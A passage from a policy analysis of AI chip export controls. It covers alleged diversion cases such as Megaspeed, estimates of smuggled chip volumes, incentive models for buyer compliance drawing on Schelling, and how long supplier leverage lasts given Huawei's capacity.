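The seller might have discovered the false leases sooner by asking the local power company whether there was a grid connection large enough to run the chips. At about $31,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, $2.5 billion would buy some 80,000 chips. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take about 100 megawatts. A grid connection of that size is much harder to fake than a lease.

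### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, is less complete. Megaspeed was once called 7Road International and belonged to a Chinese gaming business. It took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner and Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, became managing director. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that ownership passed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, in November 2023. BIS introduced its headquarters test the same month, which may be a coincidence. When a reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address three years later, an interior design firm was there.

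Megaspeed could buy advanced chips for Malaysia and Indonesia without a licence as long as its ultimate parent was not headquartered in China and the chips did not go there. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Crypto News Navigator, citing customs figures from Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 to November 2025, containing 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

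The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

The two departments didn't say what the visit found. The visit was presumably in Singapore, but the customs records of the imports came from Malaysia and Indonesia. One visit could not settle the doubts raised by the size of the purchases. In December 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg had found a gap between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of its declared data centres. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

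Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no AI chips. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an anonymous senior Indonesian official who said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to China, possibly by private jet.

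The most specific evidence came from Chinese records, which contained serial numbers that Bloomberg used in November 2026 to identify a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the rack as a GB300 NVL72 built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Gigabyte matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Shortly before Bloomberg's report, Reuters reported that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to secure financing, and that Chinese central bank records listed much of the equipment at the same address. If those records are accurate, somebody declared the equipment to Chinese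 lenders while hiding it from American officials.

Gigabyte has not named the Malaysian customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shipping records show that a Gigabyte unit supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Gigabyte requires buyers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers, and says it doesn't know how this server reached Shanghai.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it did "lawful business",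 according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. Prosecutors had not announced any charges against Megaspeed.

The case drew public attention mainly because Alice Huang had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November and returned on the day of the listing, as 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*, reports. American officials suspect her of passing information to Beijing, which China calls "groundless".

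### Subsidiaries abroad

Some Chinese technology companies bought chips through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan. The Diffusion Rule absorbed the headquarters test in January 2025, and BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May. Whether the companies broke a condition depends on whether the test still applied after that. Compliance staff at distributors and server assemblers began asking whether the test had lapsed too, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

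"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous memo that began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026, argued that the government's decisions had in effect allowed Chinese companies to obtain the most advanced chips. BIS issued its guidance two days later, on a Sunday, and maintained that the test had applied throughout. Bloomberg then reported that Trump administration officials had spent the week arguing over whether their policy had created a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

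If BIS is right, sellers could be liable for shipments going back to November 2023. If its critics are right, the sales were lawful for 12 to 17 months, depending on whether the gap opened when BIS stopped enforcing the rule or when the rule moved the test. BIS may have been acknowledging that companies had good reason to be confused when it later let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips for now.

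These buyers would not have been hard to identify. A subsidiary's parent is often listed in public company records, and the chips could be at the location stated on the invoice. A seller that had done every check properly could still have shipped the chips because its lawyers thought no licence was needed.

### Renting without smuggling

Chinese companies could also get computing power without buying any chips. Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold computing time to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Alibaba leased capacity at many of Megaspeed's sites. Before the November 2026 rule, an inspector who found the chips in place and Alibaba using them would have seen nothing illegal.

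A customer that rents controlled chips instead of smuggling them gets a working data centre with power and maintenance, and doesn't risk having a shipment seized. But the operator can cut off its access, and its work runs on machines that someone else controls. Rented chips are easier for the United States to deal with than smuggled ones, because American officials can still threaten the operator.

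A large rental business can also give a smuggler cover. If a company has Chinese tenants asking for more capacity, an order for tens of thousands of chips will not look unusual. To find out whether some of the chips had gone to China, an investigator would have to compare the company's imports with the chips installed at each site, as Bloomberg tried to do with Megaspeed.

### How many chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so CNAS used partial evidence to produce the most widely used estimate, published in 2025. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the central figure is a rough guide at best.

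Most evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from individual cases and partial counts. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of an October 2025 New York Times article, cites experts who thought smuggling networks had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. The figures below measure different things and overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Source | What it covers | Amount |
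|---|---|---|
| CNAS | All chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Financial Times, in Transformer | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion |
| Department of Justice | Company-1's purchases, 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion, with at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks |
| C4ADS | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million |
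| Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* | One smuggling case, with charges in November 2026 | 917 servers |

The C4ADS total is small because its researchers used six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. They say it almost certainly understates the trade. Their method would have missed chips shipped in unmarked boxes, as Company-1 allegedly did.

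At $31,000 a chip, the Financial Times figure is equivalent to about 32,000 chips in three months, or nearly 130,000 a year. That is close to the CNAS estimate for 2024, although the number would be lower if smuggled chips sold for more than the normal price. The $510 million that prosecutors describe would have bought about 16,000 chips in less than a month, four times the Johor firm's order.

The number of smuggled chips is large compared with some of China's lawful purchases. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has a TPP of about 2,400, against nearly 16,000 for an H100. If the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were all H100s, they could do as much arithmetic as about 930,000 H20s, or about half the 1.8 million that the CAIS Action Fund gives as Chinese demand. But by McGuire's estimate, lawful sales under the January 2026 rule could have reached about a million H200s, seven times the number of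 chips smuggled in 2024.

Renting chips abroad may have mattered as much as smuggling them. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 chips in under three years, and a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. If half of the chips were B200s and the rest H100s, their combined computing power would equal that of about 220,000 H100s. Investigators are still trying to establish how many served Chinese tenants and how many were sent to China. Either would have helped Chinese developers, but only sending the chips to China was illegal at the time.

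### Which checks would have caught them

| Route | Location check | User check | Use check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company resells to China | Yes, if the chips have to report by a deadline | Possibly, by comparing orders with power and space | No |
| Replicas shown to inspectors | Yes, with attestation; no, if inspectors only read labels | Possibly, as above | No |
| Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | No, because the chips stay where declared | Yes, from ownership records | No |
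| Lawful rental to Chinese companies | No | Yes, by checking tenants, but there was no breach to find before November 2026 | No |

Location checks would have worked best against Company-1, provided the seller refused to accept storage as an excuse. Chips in storage can't respond to a check, and both Company-1's supposed stock and the racks in Indonesia were uninstalled. The terms of sale could require the buyer to switch the chips on and have them report within, say, 60 days of delivery. That deadline would have come too late to prevent the alleged diversion of $510 million in servers that spring, but it could have stopped later deliveries. Some honest buyers would also miss the deadline because their buildings were late, so they would need a way to ask for more time.

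Checks on users would have done more about the subsidiaries and tenants, whose chips did not need to move. They might also have exposed Company-1, but only if the checker had looked beyond the documents that Company-1 supplied.

Checking what the chips were computing would not have helped much with any of these routes, because they all concern where the chips went or who controlled them. None involved an approved customer that also did forbidden work, like the drug-research tenant in Johor. Such breaches may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because they leave no missing server, false lease or serial number to find.

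## Do suppliers act on what they find?

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put it on the Entity List in November 2026. Other buyers could see how long this took and draw conclusions about what to expect under their own terms. Buyers have little reason to comply if failing a check has no consequences, or if the supplier may cut them off even after they pass.

### What the buyer has to lose

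Suppose the Johor firm expects to make $60 million from its next order of chips, and a Chinese tenant it has no licence to serve offers it $12 million for secret use of the chips it already has. The supplier may or may not detect the breach, and may or may not stop the order if it does. The order may also fall through for reasons unrelated to the firm's conduct, such as a new export rule or a false alarm. A penalty costs the firm nothing if it was going to lose the order anyway, so:

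expected cost of breach = chance of detection × chance of punishment × (1 − chance of losing the order anyway) × $60 million

A firm that cares only about money will comply if this comes to more than $12 million.

| Supplier | Detection | Punishment if detected | Order lost anyway | Expected cost of breach | Firm's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and predictable | 50% | 80% | 10% | $21.6 million | Comply |
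| Rarely checks | 20% | 80% | 10% | $8.6 million | Breach |
| Checks well, rarely punishes | 90% | 20% | 10% | $9.7 million | Breach |
| Strict but unpredictable | 50% | 80% | 60% | $9.6 million | Breach |

If the supplier detects half of all breaches and punishes 80 percent of those, the firm does better by cheating when it thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of losing the order even if it complies. If it is certain to lose the order, the threat of withholding chips won't deter it, however thorough the inspections. A fine would still hurt the firm, but BIS may be unable to collect one in Malaysia.

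Real firms also care about the law and their reputation, and they expect more than one future order, so many would comply at worse odds than these. But the example shows why better trackers and more inspectors may not be enough.

### Threats need assurances

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, made the same point about military threats in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He wrote in the chapter *The Art of Commitment* that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A gunman who threatens to shoot if his opponent takes another step must also convince him that he won't be shot if he stops. In the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling adds that the victim may need to be told what the threatener does not want.

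Schelling distinguished threats meant to stop someone from acting from threats meant to make someone act. Assurances are harder to give with the second kind, because the other side may suspect that more demands will follow. Many chip conditions are demands to act, such as installing a tracker, opening a building or handing over a list of tenants. The Johor firm may wonder whether Washington will want a remote off switch next year if the firm accepts Fleet Intelligence this year.

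In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had later demanded more from Vietnam. The first group was about 13 percent less willing to resist. When the story made China stronger than the United States, respondents found its threat more believable and its promise of restraint less believable, but overall they were more willing to give way. The respondents were members of the public imagining a military crisis, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much assurances would matter to a company buying chips.

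Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the "assurance dilemma" and suggests three ways to ease it. The side making the threat can separate its demands, so that meeting one of them earns some relief. It can show that it controls anyone else who might impose the punishment. And it can tell the target what it already knows, so that the target gives nothing away by confessing.

The United States has trouble showing buyers who controls the punishment. BIS said in announcing the November rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A buyer who satisfies BIS officials therefore can't be sure it has satisfied the people who set the policy, or Congress, which may soon ban sales that BIS would allow.

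### Supply that came and went

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed data-centre operators more chips if they met strict security standards. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS shelved the rule in May 2025 after industry and American allies protested, then repealed most of it in November 2026. An operator that spent the months before May preparing for approval would have gained less than a government that protested against the rule.

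Chinese buyers of the H20 had even less influence over their supply. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. Neither the April restriction nor its reversal was a response to how Chinese buyers had behaved. The administration reopened sales while negotiating with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a good reason to steer companies away from it.

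In December 2025, eight months after restricting the H20, Trump agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200 to China. The terms depend partly on the buyer's conduct, but a Chinese company planning its 2027 purchases could probably predict its access better from trade talks, or from the defence bill now in Congress, than from its own compliance record. In June 2026, customers Anthropic had already vetted also lost access to two of its models when a government order led the company to shut them off for everyone.

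Schelling thought that if a country couldn't define every breach in advance, a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable" might discourage others from probing for loopholes. That unpredictability could deter a Malaysian reseller from trying a sale that is barely legal, but only if those who probe expect to suffer more than those who don't. Restricting the H20 didn't meet this condition, because it hit every Chinese buyer equally.

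### What buyers and allies concluded

The countries most affected by the November rule have asked for a way to prove that their companies are honest. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said the government would try to ensure that legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to AI chips (Ng 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). The government also called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

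Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and Garekar (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026) writes that the rule could "snuff out" the region's boom. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, and the threat seems to be working there. But BIS imposed the licence requirement on the whole country, so an honest firm in Johor faces much the same burden as a suspicious one until BIS rules on its application.

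Chinese companies face threats from both the US and Chinese governments. Fisher-Owens told the risk-data company Kharon that some would cooperate with American checks to please their American or European suppliers. He expected cooperation to become harder now that Beijing had told companies to ignore some US sanctions. A company that complies with US demands could be penalized in China.

### Too few inspectors

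BIS's $235 million budget for fiscal 2026 would buy about 7,600 H100s at their 2025 price, or almost two purchase orders the size of the Johor firm's. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told Congress in written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, how much of that would go to enforcement.

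| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The president requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), but Congress provided $68 million less. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the gap.

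In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers overseas. Officers did roughly 1,600 end-use checks on all kinds of dual-use goods that fiscal year, or about 135 each. An officer who visits two or three companies a week has little time to switch on 59 chips at each company and verify their identity.

Agents who investigate breaches are also stretched, averaging 26 cases and 19 further leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Money hasn't been the only problem. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its positions rose by only 45 percent, from 403 to 585. BIS also had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

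### Whom the fines reach

According to Kessler, BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 its administrative penalties were already double the previous year's. The largest settlement he listed was $252 million, with the equipment maker Applied Materials. The design-software company Cadence paid $95 million and the German engineering company Bosch $36 million. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Lutnick's argument that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* lends this some support, reporting that an enforcement budget of $87 million brought in $192 million in penalties in fiscal 2025.

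But an agency that has to earn its budget will tend to pursue companies that can pay. Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch all have large American businesses, while a shell company in Johor may have vanished before BIS fines it. For Applied Materials, which sells about $28 billion a year, $252 million is only about three days' revenue.

The law also limits fines to twice the value of the illegal shipment. If an exporter makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, even the maximum fine won't deter it unless it expects more than a 25 percent chance of having to pay. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, and managers can go to prison. Those penalties probably worry a large seller more than a fine does.

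CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) points out that the government has been doing less training and outreach. This makes honest exporters more likely to break the rules by accident, and fining them does little to stop smugglers.

### Who loses money by enforcing

Nvidia cut off Megaspeed the month after Commerce asked for its sales records, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a very large customer, for about two years before that.

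Accounts differ on what the government did next. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report to that effect. According to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026), the Times account comes mostly from unnamed officials. They say Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Kessler, and that the Justice Department later asked to take over the case. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". A criminal investigation by the Justice Department would be an ordinary reason for Commerce to step back.

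The accusations go beyond Megaspeed. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), one source said that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) includes similar complaints from former officials. Former employees may have grievances, and Commerce agents helped build the case against the three men affiliated with Super Micro. Still, smugglers who read these reports would probably think punishment less likely, whether or not the reports are accurate.

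A government that takes a share of each sale also loses revenue whenever it cuts off a buyer. If China had bought the million or so H200s that McGuire thought the January terms would allow, at roughly the price of an H100, a 25 percent tariff would have raised about $7.75 billion, or 33 times BIS's budget. China isn't buying them at present.

Public embarrassment can instead push officials to tighten controls. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the November rule followed reports that Commerce had ignored smuggling, and came as Trump left to meet Xi. The article also says Trump often makes punitive threats over technology before such meetings. Buyers may therefore wonder whether Washington would trade the rule away at the next meeting.

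### Getting back in

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that relied on American chips, is the best-known case of a buyer regaining access after a breach. In 2017 it admitted shipping American goods to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and banned it from receiving American exports for seven years. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations.

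BIS lifted the ban in July 2018, after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, and agreed to replace its board and pay for ten years for a compliance team chosen by BIS. The terms set out exactly what ZTE had to do, and it stood to lose the escrow if it lied again. But President Trump, who was negotiating over trade with China at the time, had already said he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business because the ban was causing too many job losses in China. Other buyers could conclude that a company can negotiate an end to a ban if it is important enough to its government.

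Companies that come off the Unverified List after a clean check are a less dramatic and probably better precedent. The Entity List, which now includes Megaspeed, is harder to leave. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even after it has reformed.

### Making the threats and promises believable

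BIS could publish in advance the penalty for each kind of breach, the deadline for responding and the steps that restore supply. It could also promise approved buyers that their terms won't change for, say, three years as long as they comply. This would make breaches more likely to be punished and buyers who comply less likely to lose supply. But governments can rewrite published rules, as buyers saw with the Diffusion Rule. A supplier could make its promise more expensive to break by agreeing to compensate buyers it cuts off without cause, but a government is unlikely to pay compensation for changing its mind about national security.

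**Graduated penalties.** Officials may hesitate to cut off a friendly country's largest data centre over a late report, but they could easily hold back part of its next shipment. In the example above, a supplier that detects 90 percent of breaches but cuts off only 20 percent of the offenders it catches imposes an expected cost of $9.7 million. If it instead withheld half the order from 90 percent of them, the expected cost would be about $21.9 million and the firm would comply. BIS already does something similar for lesser violations, offering settlements that require training and better compliance instead of a fine, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance*.

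Companies may treat small penalties as a cost of doing business, though, as Kessler says many used to treat export controls. Schelling illustrated the risk with a child who is told to stay out of the water, dips his feet in, and then wades a little further each time nobody objects. A data centre might test its limit on Chinese tenants the same way. Penalties would have to rise quickly for repeated breaches, and should probably start high for false records.

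Accredited private auditors could inspect many more sites than BIS can. But they would mainly improve detection, and the example shows that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. BIS would still decide on the penalty, and officials willing to drop a case could also ignore an auditor's report. To reduce that risk, auditors could send serious findings to Congress or an inspector general at the same time as to BIS, though exporters would object to politicians seeing their customers' records.

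**A multilateral body to judge breaches.** A panel of several supplier countries would have less reason than the United States to protect Nvidia's sales or use a buyer's licence in trade talks. Buyers might also trust its assurances more. But members would have allies to protect, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in 2008 largely because the United States asked it to. A panel that needed everyone's agreement would also often fail to reach a decision. Russia, for example, can block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on dual-use goods, because it works by consensus.

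Members would also have to share evidence, which even friendly governments find difficult. According to Ng, Singapore's home ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro.

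## How long does the leverage last?

When a supplier stops selling chips, the buyer keeps those already in its data centres and loses only future deliveries. The effect depends on how many more chips the buyer needs. A hospital group with enough chips to read its scans could carry on for years. A company trying to build the world's best model would fall behind within months, because its rivals would keep buying.

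### A fleet with no new chips

By the end of 2025, the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Suppose a state-backed buyer owned 10 percent of this computing power when its suppliers cut it off. It would have 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 1.7 million Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using.

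The buyer's share now depends on two rates. The first is the growth of the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so assume that the total stock also grows 2.5 times a year. The second is the rate at which the buyer's own chips fail. Assume that it loses 5 percent a year and can't replace them, which is probably pessimistic, since the supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced only 0.45 percent. Then:

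share after t years = 10% × (0.95 ÷ 2.5)^t

| How the buyer holds its chips | At the cut-off | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns them all | 10% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Owns half, rents half | 5% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Rents them all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Owns them, with licences that expire each quarter | 10% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Owns them all, but the world's stock grows only 1.5 times a year | 10% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

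Almost all of the decline in the buyer's share comes from other people's purchases. After four years 81 percent of the buyer's chips would still be working, and even if none had failed, its share would be only 0.26 percent. The buyer would fall behind the leading developers even faster. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, a buyer that started slightly ahead of OpenAI would have 28 percent as much after one year and 7 percent after two.

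Before the cut-off, the buyer depended heavily on new supply. By the same arithmetic, keeping its 10 percent share for one more year would have required another 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or 62 percent of the fleet it would then have owned. If the world's stock grew only 1.5 times a year, it would have needed 1.1 million, or 37 percent. Growth is quite likely to slow at some point. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and doubts that computing can keep growing at its current rate unless AI transforms the economy.

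A data centre can end a tenant's access the same day, but Nvidia can influence the data centre only through its future orders. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere can more easily afford to drop a Chinese tenant when Nvidia asks. Withholding new chips from a data centre works more slowly, because it can keep renting out the chips it has. By May 2026 the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, so if Nvidia had stopped selling to the Johor firm then, the firm would have earned more than before from its existing 4,000 chips.

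The row for expiring licences assumes that a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence lapses, as in the RAND design. The buyer would have up to three months of normal use left and then almost nothing. No chip on sale works this way. A buyer who knew the supplier could stop its whole fleet would also have a much stronger reason to look for other chips.

### Needing fewer chips

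A buyer that has fallen behind the frontier may still be able to do more each year with the chips it has. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years the buyer's surviving chips could do about 66 times as many of today's training jobs as the full fleet could at the start. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level.

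According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026 while its computing grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. A buyer that has been cut off wouldn't get all of these gains. Some may come from the design of newer chips, which it couldn't get, though it could still use published methods and open-weight models.

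The threat to withhold chips should therefore worry a state that wants to lead in AI much more than it worries an army that only wants a model to pick out tanks in aerial photographs. The army may already own enough chips, and it needs fewer of them for that task every year.

### Chinese chips in 2026

Leverage also depends on whether the buyer can get chips from someone else. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, the telecoms company that leads China's effort to replace Nvidia, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its total output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. If the buyer in the example received all of Huawei's chips, its share after a year would be 5.6 percent instead of 3.8.

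Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Price narrows the difference somewhat. If an Ascend 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar. At those prices, the two may be equal in memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some work.

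Two shortages hold Huawei back, and the first is in processor manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will make their own before 2030. SMIC therefore fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last.

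The second shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use them up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will contain Chinese HBM.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity | 750,000 |
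| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. But Chinese memory production is growing fast. Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic suppliers provide in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's larger problem will be how little computing each of its chips does with its memory. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but equal to most of the 20 million the world had bought by the end of 2025.

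Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but it hasn't published the figures needed to tell how well such a system would work. Huawei's software is also a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

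The largest Huawei data centre with a published Epoch AI estimate, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, suggests a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These figures are also estimates, based partly on satellite images.

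Chinese accounts are more optimistic. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Epoch AI expects systems built on the 960 in late 2027, so its forecast may be slightly too slow. But an earlier launch date doesn't give Huawei the memory it needs to build the chip in large numbers.

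### A small buyer has more choice than a large one

Huawei can't supply a frontier developer, but it could supply the Johor firm. Measured by arithmetic speed, an order equivalent to 4,000 H200s is less than half a percent of Huawei's 2026 output. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Beijing would have to spare the chips while Chinese companies are short of them, and the Johor firm's tenants would have to put up with Huawei's software. Beijing might still think half a percent of output worth giving up to win over a government that resents American licences.

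CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to benefit too if buyers tire of American conditions, because their products would look politically neutral even where they were not technically better. Many of these companies would rely on TSMC to make their designs, and BIS already regulates what contract factories may make for some customers. The United States may therefore lose leverage over small buyers before it loses leverage over large ones, even though small buyers have less political influence.

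### What Beijing lets its companies buy

Washington can have leverage over Chinese companies without having it over the Chinese government. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies that wanted the chips, but Beijing had not allowed large shipments into the mainland. The combined arithmetic speed of those chips is about two-thirds that of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year.

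Beijing has let in some H200s. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese chips for running finished models. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000.

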